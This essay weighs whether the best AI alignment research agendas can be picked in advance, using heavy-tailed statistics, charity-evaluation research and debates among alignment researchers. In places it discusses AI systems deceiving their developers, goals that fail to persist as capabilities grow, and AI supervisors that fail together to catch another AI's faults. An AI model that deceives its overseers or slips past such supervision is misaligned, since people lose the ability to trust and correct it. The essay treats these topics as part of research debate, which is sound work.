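# Can the most valuable AI alignment research agendas be identified in advance?

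## What it means for an agenda's value to be visible in advance

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. The field has no settled method. Most of its researchers work within a research agenda, in which several people spend years pursuing one idea for making progress on a problem. In one agenda, learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they preferred. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained network to find out how it produces its outputs. Agent foundations uses mathematics to study what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite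 sides in front of a human judge.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links into research agendas. For many agendas, it gives a theory of change, which is a short account of how the work would make AI safer if it succeeded. The agendas differ greatly in size. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on adjusting models through training, while 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

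Funders, laboratories and researchers have to choose among agendas before the results are in. If a few agendas eventually account for most of what the field achieves, it would matter a great deal which ones got people and money early, but only if someone could have told them apart at the time. The most valuable agendas may be obvious afterwards even if nobody could have identified them in advance. Much of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from writers on charity and job performance, who faced the same problem.

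### Value before and after the results

An agenda's ex post value is what it turned out to contribute, as judged by someone who has seen the results. Its ex ante value is its expected contribution, given the information available at a stated time before the results. Realised skew is the concentration of ex post value in a few agendas, and predicted skew is the equivalent for ex ante value.

*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a lottery in which a thousand people each buy a ticket and one wins. Before the draw, every ticket has the same expected value, a thousandth of the prize, even though one will turn out to be worth the whole prize and the other 999 nothing.

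Now suppose one buyer learns that the winning number is even. For her, 500 tickets have doubled in expected value and the other 500 are worthless. The best tenth of the tickets holds 20% of the expected prize money by her estimate, 10% by the other buyers' estimate, and 100% for someone who has watched the draw. Each of them is right given the information they have. The same is true of agendas. When a judge cannot tell a group of agendas apart, she assigns each one the average of the expected values she would assign after learning more about them. Further information, correctly used, can therefore spread the expected values further apart or leave them unchanged, but on average it cannot bring them closer together. A well-informed judge may see a few outstanding agendas where a newcomer sees many of roughly equal value.

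When an agenda is rated matters as much as who rates it. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) distinguish prediction made in advance from "peeking", or forecasting an outcome after watching its early stages. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but it can't help a studio decide which film to make. Someone who rates an agenda after its first papers have drawn a following is also peeking. The rating may be accurate and useful, but it would not show that the agenda's founders or first funders could have known its value.

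Even for a single success, the value expected in advance can differ from the value achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord has roughly estimated that eradicating smallpox saved lives for about $25 each. As 80,000 Hours points out, the campaign might have failed, so its expected cost-effectiveness at the time was lower than its cost-effectiveness in hindsight.

### Heavy tails and top shares

A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare extreme cases hold a large share of the total. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review on job performance, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd use a more exact test. They average how far the cases above some threshold exceed it. If that average keeps growing as the threshold rises, the tail is heavy. Wealth, unlike height, passes this test, because people with more than a billion dollars exceed that threshold by far more on average than people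 with more than a million exceed theirs.

Daniel and Todd advise against treating heavy-tailedness as a yes-or-no matter. They compare distributions by top share, the fraction of the total held by the top 1% or 10% of cases. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than four fifths of the market value. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of citations, and among applicants for jobs of medium complexity, such as cook, the top 1% would produce 3.7% of the output. Scientists are therefore much closer to cooks than to start-ups on this measure, even though citations are heavy-tailed and cooks' output is not. These figures describe people and companies, so they are not evidence of how skewed the value of alignment agendas is, but the same measure can be applied to agendas.

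The measured skew in value depends on which agendas are counted. A list that includes every abandoned idea will show a larger top share than a list of established programmes. Arb Research concede that their review tries to include early-stage work but mostly fails, so it mainly covers problems that someone can already write a paper on. A measurement of skew based on that list would miss many of the agendas whose value is hardest to foresee.

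### When predicted value is heavy-tailed

Daniel and Todd also give a formal definition. Y is the ex post value of an agenda, and X is whatever a judge can measure beforehand. The ex ante value is the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average of Y over all agendas with the same X. If X predicts Y perfectly, the ex ante value equals Y. If X doesn't help predict Y, as with the ordinary ticket buyer, the ex ante value equals E[Y], which is the same for every agenda.

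Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that value is the product of the measurable factor X and an unmeasured factor X′, and that the two are independent. Then

E[Y | X] = E[X · X′ | X] = X · E[X′ | X] = X · E[X′]

The second step holds because X is a known number once the judge has measured it, so it can move outside the expectation. The third step holds because X and X′ are independent, so knowing X doesn't change the expected value of X′, and E[X′] is the same constant for all agendas. Predicted values are therefore X times a constant. Their distribution has the same shape as that of X, so it is heavy-tailed if and only if X is heavy-tailed, however widely the unmeasured factor X′ varies.

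Daniel and Todd illustrate this with another lottery, in which people buy different numbers of tickets. The winnings are heavy-tailed and ticket purchases predict them, but the predicted winnings are only as unequal as the purchases. For an agenda, X might be the team's skill, ranging from half to twice the average, and X′ might be whether the founding idea is right. Skill would then predict value, but no agenda could have more than four times the expected value of another, even if one of them went on to produce a thousand times as much as the rest. So a correlation between an early sign and later success does not establish predicted skew unless the sign tracks whatever makes the tail heavy.

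Realised values alone are not enough to identify that factor. A heavy tail in Y is compatible with a heavy tail in X, with a heavy tail in X′ alone, and with no heavy-tailed factor at all, since a product of many modest factors is often heavy-tailed. The last possibility is relevant here because agendas tend to rest on long chains of conditions. Arb Research list about a dozen assumptions behind the work that adjusts models through training, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive without practice. If an agenda's value depends on many such things at once, a product is a natural first model. Daniel and Todd consider a case with 50 measurable factors and 50 unmeasurable ones, all independent. The measurable half is itself a product of many factors, so predicted value is also heavy-tailed, though less so than realised value. How much of an agenda's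 value is visible in advance depends on how many of the factors a judge can observe early, and how much each of them varies.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted a model of citations to physics papers. It multiplies an ability factor, fixed for each scientist, by a luck factor drawn afresh for each paper. In Daniel and Todd's calculation from that model, the top tenth of scientists hold 21% of the ability factor, while the top tenth of papers hold 38% of the luck factor. Luck accounts for most of the variation between single papers, but it largely averages out over a career, so differences in ability do more to explain who ends up with the most citations. Luck averages out less across the papers of an agenda because they share a founding idea. If that idea is wrong, all of them suffer.

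The independence assumption can fail in a way that raises predicted skew. If agendas that look good early attract better researchers and more money, then X′ tends to be larger where X is larger, so E[X′ | X] is no longer constant. A modest early difference can then grow into a large difference in expected value. Daniel and Todd mention such "success begets success" dynamics as one reason to expect heavy-tailed predictions even from a thin-tailed predictor. This mechanism is plausible for agendas, though it means the judge is partly predicting other people's enthusiasm, not only the agenda's merit.

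### How much of the variance is predictable

Shape is one side of the matter and quantity is the other. For any X, the variance of ex post value splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variance of the predictions, and the second is the variance that remains among agendas that looked the same beforehand. Martin and colleagues use the second term as a fraction of the total, F = E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y), in a model where X stands for "skill", broadly defined to include quality and appeal. They call a world where F is close to 0 a skill world and one where it is close to 1 a luck world. The predictable fraction, 1 − F, is the R² that prediction studies commonly report.

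Their own study shows that R² depends on what the forecaster knows, even when the inequality in outcomes stays the same. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. Models that used only the content of the tweet and its past success stayed well below an R² of 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on the subset of tweets for which every feature was available.

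The remaining half could come from missing information or from chance in the process. Better evaluation can shrink only the part due to missing information. Martin and colleagues lean towards chance, because one crude feature (the user's past success) predicted almost as well as all the features together. This is suggestive, but they acknowledge that features of a kind nobody collected might have done better. They also simulated a Twitter-like network in which the forecaster knew everything knowable in advance. Forecasts could be much more accurate there, but small errors in judging quality greatly reduced their accuracy.

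Some subjects are even harder to predict. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review article, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a large collaborative attempt to predict how people's lives turn out, using data collected from families over 15 years. The best models reached an R² of around 0.2 for several outcomes. Their predictions bunched near the average while the true values varied widely, as expected when only a small part of the variation is predictable.

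### A worked example

A numerical example makes the relation between realised and predicted skew easier to judge. Suppose the ex post value of agendas follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of value follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 2. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for alignment agendas. An agenda at the 90th percentile is then worth about 13 times the median agenda, and one at the 99th percentile about 105 times.

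To find the top share, write Y as e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, leaving out a constant that affects all agendas alike. The top tenth are the agendas with Z above z = 1.28. Their share of the value comes from counting each agenda in proportion to its value, which means multiplying the bell curve by e^(σZ). After rescaling, the result is another bell curve of the same width whose centre has moved from 0 to σ. The share of value above z is the area of the shifted curve beyond that point:

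top share = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For σ = 2, the formula gives Φ(0.72), so the top tenth of agendas hold about 76% of the value.

Suppose next that a judge can predict a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of value. The log-variance is 2² = 4, so the measurable factor contributes 1 and the unmeasured factor 3. Since ex ante value is the measurable factor times a constant, it is also log-normal, with a log standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of agendas by ex ante value then account for Φ(−0.28), or about 39%, of the total. The table shows this share for other degrees of foresight.

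| Predictable share of log-variance | Log standard deviation of ex ante value | Share held by top 10% by expectation | Share held by top 1% by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 26% | 5% |
| 25% | 1 | 39% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 55% | 18% |
| All | 2 | 76% | 37% |

Because ex ante values are averages of ex post values, a funder who backed that top tenth would also capture, on average, 39% of the realised total. That is about four times what she would capture by picking at random and about half what she would capture with hindsight. Predicting even a tenth of the log-variance raises the share from 10% to 26%, but foresight helps less at the very top. With a quarter of the log-variance predictable, the best 1% by expectation hold a quarter of the value of the true best 1%, so a judge can be good at drawing up a shortlist and still poor at picking the single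 best agenda.

All this assumes that the judge uses her information correctly. Actual estimates contain errors, and the agenda with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated even when each estimate is unbiased, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

The share of variance a judge predicts also depends on the scale used. In the example, the judge predicts 25% of the variance in the logarithm of value but only about 3% of the variance in value itself, (e − 1)/(e⁴ − 1), because a few enormous outcomes account for most of the latter. The predicted values can therefore be substantially skewed even when R² on the raw scale is very low, and comparisons between studies mean little unless we know which scale each study used.

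### Compared with what?

An agenda's value, Y, is the difference it makes compared with a world in which nobody pursued it. Nobody can observe that world, so Y can't be read directly off the agenda's results. If another group would have reached the same result a year later, the agenda brought the result forward by a year, however celebrated the result was. Y therefore has to be estimated even in hindsight, though from much better evidence than is available in advance.

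Counting the agendas that address the same problem helps only a little in judging the value of any one of them. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 for the difficulty of building systems that accept shutdown and correction. Losing one of the 24 might do more harm than losing one of the 6, despite the larger number of alternatives, if the other 23 depend on methods developed in the lost agenda.

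When an agenda's value is easy to see, additional funding for it can be worth less. 80,000 Hours observes that if even 1% of the people in a field follow the evidence, they will take the best 1% of opportunities first. Its example is childhood vaccination, which large donors already fund almost completely. An alignment agenda with obvious merit will probably find support too. One more grant may then change very little, even if the agenda remains the most valuable in the field. Anyone ranking agendas therefore has to say whether they are comparing whole agendas or the next grant to each.

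The difference an agenda makes can also be negative. It might speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it makes them safer, or give their builders false confidence. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the usual reasons to expect a heavy tail of benefits are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harms. One of their arguments is that a project with a big goal may crowd out a more competent group that would otherwise have pursued the same goal. If the project then fails where that group would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the hoped-for gain.

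Displacing other work can greatly reduce an agenda's value. Suppose success is worth 100, and an agenda with a 50% chance of success displaces a group that would have had an independent 40% chance. There is a 30% chance that the agenda succeeds where the group would have failed, a gain of 100, and a 20% chance that it fails where the group would have succeeded, a loss of 100. Otherwise it makes no difference. The agenda's ex ante value is therefore 10, although anyone who looked only at its successes would credit it with 100 each time. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 40%. How often real agendas displace better ones is unknown.

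Harmful programmes are fairly common in other fields. 80,000 Hours found that about 70 (19%) of the roughly 370 US social policies in one database had negative benefits. The harms were also heavy-tailed, with a mean ten times the median.

The measurements above don't work well when some agendas have negative value. A log-normal distribution can't include negative values, and top shares stop being meaningful when losses offset gains. If the best agenda contributes 100 and all the others together contribute −60, the best one accounts for 250% of the total, and if the total is zero, the share is undefined. 80,000 Hours handled the social policies by tabulating gains and harms separately, which works when the results are known. It doesn't work in advance, when a single agenda may have a good chance of a large benefit and a smaller chance of a large harm. The expected value of such an agenda has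 to include both possibilities, and Kokotajlo and Oprea note that a whole class of projects can be harmful on balance even if almost every project in it does some good.

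## The view that the best agendas can be identified early

Some people who study or fund research think large differences between agendas are visible early enough to act on. Different writers defend different parts of this view. Writers on charity argue that value is the product of several factors, some of them already known, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to act as if the differences are large. Some alignment researchers reject agendas that they think wouldn't solve the main problem even if they succeeded.

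### Multiplying the factors

An agenda's expected contribution depends on how much of the problem it would solve, how likely it is to work, and whether AI developers would use the result. A researcher deciding whether to join must also consider how many people already work on it, because an extra person usually adds less to a crowded agenda. These factors multiply, so a safety method that works perfectly but costs too much for any developer to use does little good, however important the problem is.

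The table compares two agendas, using invented figures.

| Factor | Agenda A | Agenda B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the problem solved if it works | 20% | 10% | 2 times |
| Chance that it works | 20% | 10% | 2 times |
| Chance that developers use the result | 50% | 25% | 2 times |
| Researchers already working on it | 10 | 50 | 5 times |

Agenda A would solve 2% of the alignment problem in expectation and agenda B 0.25%, so A as a whole is worth eight times as much. B also has five times as many researchers already. If that crowding cuts the value of an extra researcher to a fifth, joining A is worth 40 times as much as joining B. A funder can therefore find a large difference between the two without believing anything extreme about either.

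The same arithmetic applies to a whole field. If an agenda's value is the product of four independent and equally variable factors, the logarithm of its value is the sum of their logarithms. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the log standard deviation of the product is twice that of one factor. Suppose each factor is log-normal and one standard deviation doubles or halves it. The top tenth of agendas would then hold 28% of the total value if only one factor varied, and 54% if all four did. A judge who knew the four factors for each agenda would know all of these differences in value in advance.

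Charity data give this view some support. In an 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd points out that effect sizes ignore cost and are the same for curing a fifth of patients of a cold as for curing a fifth of patients of cancer. In the health and education datasets he checked, dividing by cost widened the spread between programmes. He expects the same of the programmes in AidGrade, an international development database whose effect sizes roughly follow a bell curve, but he did not do the calculation. Some of the factors that make programmes differ are visible beforehand. Malaria kills people in Burkina Faso at about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India, so a donor knows before buying bednets where they will do more good.

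The spread shrinks if the factors offset one another. If the number of researchers on each agenda were exactly proportional to its importance, importance and crowding would cancel out, and the top tenth would account for 38% of the value of joining instead of 54%. Todd doesn't expect charity to be an especially efficient market, which is one reason he thinks large differences remain.

Whether the factors multiply also matters. Daniel and Todd report that industrial psychologists disagree about whether traits such as intelligence and personality multiply or add up to produce job performance. A 2017 meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues supports addition, and a sum of modest factors usually has a thin tail. But most of that evidence comes from ordinary jobs. Multiplication fits better when every step has to succeed, as in the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production,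 named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An agenda with ten such steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance, and 11% of the time if each has an 80% chance. However, an agenda that fails at its main goal may still train researchers or produce tools that others use. Those benefits count even when a step fails, so multiplication alone understates the value of weaker agendas.

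The harder question for this argument is how accurately anyone can estimate the factors. A funder can roughly count the researchers on an agenda, but the chance that it works is a matter of judgement. Few people could defend an estimate of 20% over one of 10%, or even 2%.

### Acting on uncertain differences

A funder may not know whether agendas differ a lot or a little in expected value. 80,000 Hours argues that even under this uncertainty, it makes sense to act as if the differences are large. Someone unsure whether charity is an efficient market, where differences are small, or an inefficient one, where they are large, should average the two possibilities. The average still has a heavy tail, meaning that a few options are expected to be much better than the rest.

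Suppose a funder gives even odds to two hypotheses about how agendas' expected values, judged in advance, are distributed. Under the thin-tailed hypothesis, they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean. Under the heavy-tailed one, they are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 2. About 6 agendas in a thousand are worth more than 20 times the average under the heavy-tailed hypothesis, and practically none are under the thin-tailed one. She should therefore expect about 3 in a thousand on average, which is still half as many as if she were certain of the heavy-tailed hypothesis.

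Daniel and Todd accept the argument but point out that the mixture becomes as heavy-tailed as the heavy-tailed hypothesis only among sufficiently rare cases. Funders usually care about a fixed group, such as the top 1%, where the mixture lies between the two hypotheses. In the example, the top 1% of agendas hold 37% of the expected value under the heavy-tailed hypothesis and 2% under the other, so the funder should expect a share of about 20%. If she gave the heavy-tailed hypothesis only one chance in ten, she should expect about 5%.

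The mixture argument also doesn't show which agendas are outstanding. It suggests there may be a lot to find, which is a reason for a funder to pay for careful evaluation but not to concentrate her money before the evaluation is done.

Daniel and Todd believe that people's performance at complex tasks shows predicted skew, but they base this more on priors and general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. They say the review left them slightly less confident that extreme predicted skew is widespread, and that common arguments for it are often too quick. They still think it is often reasonable to act on large expected differences for expert work.

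### Rejecting agendas that miss the central difficulty

Some alignment researchers think they can judge certain agendas without estimating any probabilities. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, published a post on how various plans miss the hard bits of the problem. It builds on his earlier post *A central AI alignment problem*, in which he says that aiming an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at anything at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

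One proposal Soares criticizes is training AI systems to be truthful, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If an AGI were truthful, its developers could ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares argues against relying on this as follows.

1. At some point an AI system's abilities will start to extend far beyond its training. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects that the goals its developers trained into it will not carry over equally well. His comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, only for humans to invent birth control.
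2. A plan addresses this difficulty only if it explains how a chosen goal gets into the system and stays there through the change.
3. An easier task than making an AGI truthful would be to make one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, and the task doesn't require the system to accept correction. Soares thinks that nobody knows how to do even this.
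4. Truth is harder to define than diamond. A definition has to take in the operators' state of mind, and to settle which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation.
5. Anyone who could build a reliably truthful AGI would therefore already have solved a harder version of the diamond problem. Unless truthfulness survives the change better than other goals do, the proposal assumes the solution it was meant to help find.

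If this is right, it is a powerful way to judge agendas early, because we need only a description of what an agenda is trying to do. In the table above, it would put the share of the problem solved close to zero, and no advantage in the other factors could make up for that.

The argument depends on its first step. Soares imagines a critic who calls him overconfident and points out that evolution never tried to give humans the goal of spreading their genes, whereas AI developers will be trying to give their systems particular goals. If goals and abilities carry over together, training for truthfulness could be very useful. Soares answers that clever training might work, but that he has considered many such ideas and expects them to fail. He also doesn't expect much more evidence to arrive before the change. If he is right, an early judgement is more urgent, but the lack of new evidence also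 makes his judgement very hard to check in the meantime.

Another weakness of the post is that most of its dialogues are with imaginary versions of other researchers. Soares acknowledges that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals, so some of his objections may apply to plans that nobody is pursuing. An agenda may also be worth pursuing even if it doesn't address the central difficulty, and Soares himself endorses work on other real problems.

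John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the same method against plans in which one AI supervises another. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), he compares them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that something unforeseen always goes wrong with a complicated plan, so a good plan has to let people notice errors and recover from them. But people would use an AI supervisor because they couldn't spot the relevant problems themselves, so nobody would catch the ones it missed.

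A reader who worked on data storage objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The reader added that if a supervising AI can only switch the other AI off, a failure by the supervisor leaves people no worse off than if they had never used it. Wentworth replied that error correction in storage rests on a well-tested theory of information, that nothing comparable exists for AI, and that many AI supervisors would tend to fail at the same time. This weakens the analogy with storage, but it doesn't show that a supervisor with an off switch would be useless. Wentworth said he was mainly objecting to plans that rely on such supervision as their primary safeguard.

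In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) extended the argument to research itself. He maintained that people who hand over intellectual work they couldn't do themselves usually get poor results. Jonathan Paulson, a commenter, said that this "proves way too much", since most white-collar work is done for someone else, and checking work is often easier than doing it. He gave the example of Tim Cook, who couldn't design an iPhone but runs a company that sells them. Wentworth answered that he was describing the default and not a certainty, and that people will be able to hand over more alignment research to AI as they understand alignment better. His argument therefore applies to what people could verify in 2023, and a funder deciding today would have to ask how much that has changed.

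### Research taste

Researchers often call the skill behind such judgements research taste, a sense of which problems and ideas are worth years of work. The physicist William Shockley included something like it in his 1957 explanation of why a few scientists publish so much. As Daniel and Todd recount, he suggested that output depends on many abilities multiplied together, and his list of eight starts with thinking of a good problem and includes recognising a worthwhile result. A scientist who was 50% better at all eight would produce about 26 times as much. Shockley called the idea speculation, and it concerns how many papers scientists publish, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can sense the value of a research agenda.

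Even if some researchers have good taste in agendas, a funder still has to identify them. johnswentworth thinks this is difficult without expertise. His uncle, who runs a septic business and can't write code, hired someone to make a simple customer app and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle could see that the app was bad, but he couldn't have told a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand. johnswentworth adds that placebos easily fool patients, while other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

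Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, replied that people can pay for results they don't understand if they can recognise success. President Kennedy didn't need to know rocket science to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. Louis XV couldn't have used a reward to get a smallpox vaccine, because there was no standard way at the time to test whether a treatment worked. The two commenters largely agreed that alignment is currently closer to the smallpox case. Until researchers have a good test of whether an alignment method works, a funder has little beyond reputation and argument to use in deciding whose taste to trust.

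### How much choosing well could gain

In the larger datasets that 80,000 Hours collected on charitable and public programmes, the best 2.5% were about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean, which gives them a top share of 20% to 50%. Todd thinks these figures overstate what a donor could achieve by choosing now, partly because errors in the estimates make the top programmes look better than they are and other funders have already taken some of the best opportunities. For programmes with measurable effects, he guesses that the best 2.5% are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and probably nearer 3, which would give a top share of 7.5% to 25%.

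Todd compares the best programmes with the mean because the mean is what a donor would get, on average, by choosing at random. Someone who can identify the top tenth of options, but can't distinguish between the options within it, can do at most ten times as well as chance, and only if that tenth produces all the value. For someone who can identify the top 1%, the maximum is a hundred times. Todd thinks it is optimistic to expect to identify even the top tenth in most areas.

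Alignment agendas have no agreed measure of cost-effectiveness, so they resemble the programmes missing from Todd's data, such as basic research and lobbying. Todd guesses that including such programmes would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, though he admits no data can support this. He also thinks global health is the field best suited to choosing by data, because its effects are relatively easy to measure. Alignment agendas could therefore differ more than global health programmes do, even if less of the difference is visible.

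### Why rejecting agendas is easier than ranking them

The main objection to the early-identification view is that its most concrete arguments show how to reject agendas, which is easier than choosing the best of those that remain. Soares thinks the study of natural abstractions, Wentworth's attempt to find concepts that any capable mind would share, would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded. But he doubts its key hypothesis and doesn't expect it to succeed. He would be hopeful if there were about a hundred largely unrelated agendas of this kind, with two hundred people working on them. Soares wants funders to move away from most current work, but he doesn't claim to know which of the better-aimed agendas will succeed.

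Predictions about inventions show a similar difference. Canada's Inventors Assistance Program rated inventions before they reached the market, and many inventors went ahead despite a poor rating. According to Daniel and Todd, none of the lowest-rated inventions succeeded commercially, compared with 55% of the highest-rated. The evaluators could recognise hopeless cases, but the inventions they rated highest were only slightly more likely to succeed than fail. The failures of the lowest-rated inventions are limited evidence of the evaluators' skill, because most inventions fail and a poor rating may have discouraged some inventors from trying hard. A 55% success rate may be far above average, but the ratings don't help an investor choose among the highest-rated inventions.

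Rejecting bad agendas can be valuable even if no one can rank the rest. Todd notes that if common sense can screen out the worse half of the options, and that half is nearly worthless, a random choice from the rest is worth about twice the mean of all the options. In general, correctly discarding a fraction f of the options as worthless multiplies the average value of the remainder by 1/(1 − f). A critic who could correctly discard 80% of agendas as worthless would let a funder get five times as much value from the same money.

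But critics have to be right about which agendas they discard, and they disagree. In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, an account of a discussion with Wentworth, Eli is most optimistic about using weaker AIs to align stronger ones, a class of proposals that Wentworth dismisses. Joe Carlsmith also defends research on automating alignment work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he takes some comfort in the fact that other scientific fields will also have trouble evaluating an AI's work, so companies will have strong reasons to solve the problem. He warns that the solutions could come too late, or could allow errors that are tolerable in other fields but not in alignment.

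The disagreement extends to theory. Soares counts several mostly mathematical programmes among the few that address the hard problem. But Stuart Armstrong, in an email that Soares quotes, says that years of work had convinced his group that the key insights don't lie in high-level philosophy, mathematics or modelling, and that progress now needs practical experiments. Like Soares, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that very little research addresses the core difficulties, but people who agree on that can still reject different agendas.

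A simple example shows how such disagreement makes critics' judgments less useful to a funder. Suppose two critics each reject 80 of 100 agendas, they keep none in common, and one of them is right. A funder who follows the right critic does five times as well as she would by choosing at random, but she gets nothing if she follows the wrong one. If she can't tell which critic is right, she can spread her money over all 40 agendas that either critic kept, and do two and a half times as well as chance. She would still be funding 20 worthless agendas, though, and she wouldn't know which of the other 20 was best.

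## The view that the winners show only in hindsight

Critics may reject each other's preferred agendas because some of them are making mistakes that a better judge would avoid. A more pessimistic explanation is that the information needed to identify the best agendas doesn't exist yet when funders have to choose. On this view, a few agendas turn out to be far more valuable than the rest, but even careful, well-informed judges would see only small differences in their expected value beforehand.

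### Results that wait for later inventions

A discovery can have no practical use until somebody makes another one. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the American educator Abraham Flexner (1939) recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, whom he considered the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi was inevitable and gave the credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who published the underlying theory in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither had any practical use in mind.

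Einstein's papers of 1924 and 1925 on an idealised gas are another of his examples. They seemed to have no practical significance, because every known gas turns to liquid before it gets cold enough to behave as they described. About 15 years later, they helped physicists explain why liquid helium flows so easily near absolute zero. A judge would have had to foresee that later discovery to see the value of such work early.

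Flexner chose cases that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often research that looks useless turns out to be useful. He admits that free inquiry wastes money and supports some "harmless cranks". Some of his cases suggest that contemporaries could recognise quality early. An Oxford mathematician praised Maxwell's treatise soon after it came out. Paul Ehrlich's anatomy professor noticed that Ehrlich was unusually able long before his experiments with dyes led to the methods that hospitals use to examine blood. A funder could have acted on such signs, but only by backing able people, since nobody knew what the work would be good for.

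The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so people who judge each step by how close it seems to bring them may go the wrong way. In one of their earlier experiments, an evolutionary algorithm had to produce simulated robots that could find their way through a maze. When the algorithm repeatedly copied and varied the robots that finished nearest the goal, they got stuck in dead ends near it, and the algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. When it favoured robots that finished somewhere new, it succeeded in 39.

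The maze's walls helped the search for novelty by leaving the robots few new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, that search rarely succeeded either. Research has no such limit, so a funder who rewarded only novelty could keep paying for new but useless agendas indefinitely. Stanley and Lehman also accept that objectives work well for modest goals. Their argument is strongest when nobody knows the intermediate steps.

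### Value that depends on what others build

An alignment agenda's usefulness may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose there are ten ways to build advanced AI, and each of ten agendas would work on only one of them. The agendas have the same expected value until a judge has some reason to think one design is more likely than the others. If she gives one design a 40% chance, the agenda that fits it has 40% of the total expected value. This uncertainty should matter less for work on systems due for release next year than for work on systems decades away.

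Agendas also depend on one another. Suppose one team wants to train models not to deceive people, but needs a reliable test for deception that another team is trying to develop. The training agenda is worth 100 with the test and 10 without it. If the other team has a 20% chance of success, the training agenda has an expected value of 28. That will change to 100 if the other team succeeds or 10 if it fails, even though the training agenda itself stays the same.

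Later funding can have a similar effect. In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (2014), the essayist Brian Tomasik guessed that technical work on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, which made each contribution look extremely valuable. But if the subject became a recognised part of computer science, early work would be a tiny portion of the total, and much of it would have happened anyway. In 2017 he added that the field had largely grown as he predicted. He also thought the most important effect of early work might be to cause that growth. An early agenda could therefore look redundant or decisive once the field had grown, depending on how much the agenda had caused the growth.

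### Success that attracts support

Researchers tend to join agendas that others have joined, so chance can make one agenda much larger than another that is equally good. In a simple model called Pólya's urn, two equally good agendas start with one researcher each, and each newcomer joins one of them with a probability equal to its current share of researchers. After many arrivals, every division of the field between the two is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one agenda has more than nine tenths of the researchers.

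If one agenda starts with two researchers and the other with one, the first ends up larger 75% of the time. If they start with 20 and 10, the first ends up larger about 97% of the time. A forecaster who waits can therefore predict the larger agenda very well, but only by observing the early stages of the process.

The model leaves out the quality of each agenda, which also affects where researchers go. An agenda with more researchers isn't necessarily more valuable, since extra people can't make a false founding idea true. Luck in recruitment matters most where several agendas would work if enough people pursued them.

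### Judges who never learn the result

Judges could overcome some of these difficulties if they knew which of their past choices had worked. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions*, an essay on charity, explains why they often can't find out. Suppose a campaign against corruption raises a country's economic growth by one percentage point a year. Growth varies so much, and so few countries could run the campaign, that nobody could tell afterwards whether it had worked. Funders then couldn't learn from the results which kinds of campaign to choose.

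The essay leaves out work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but the problem seems at least as bad there. If advanced AI systems turn out to be safe, people may not know which agenda made them safe, or whether they would have been safe anyway. Researchers get some feedback, for example by checking whether a method finds faults they planted in a model. But someone judging agendas can learn to predict such results without learning to predict how much they will matter for later systems.

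### Side effects and further study

Tomasik argues instead that people usually overestimate how much charities differ in expected value, by which he means the expected value someone would assign after years of studying a charity. He suspects that many charities differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and charities within one field probably by less than 5.

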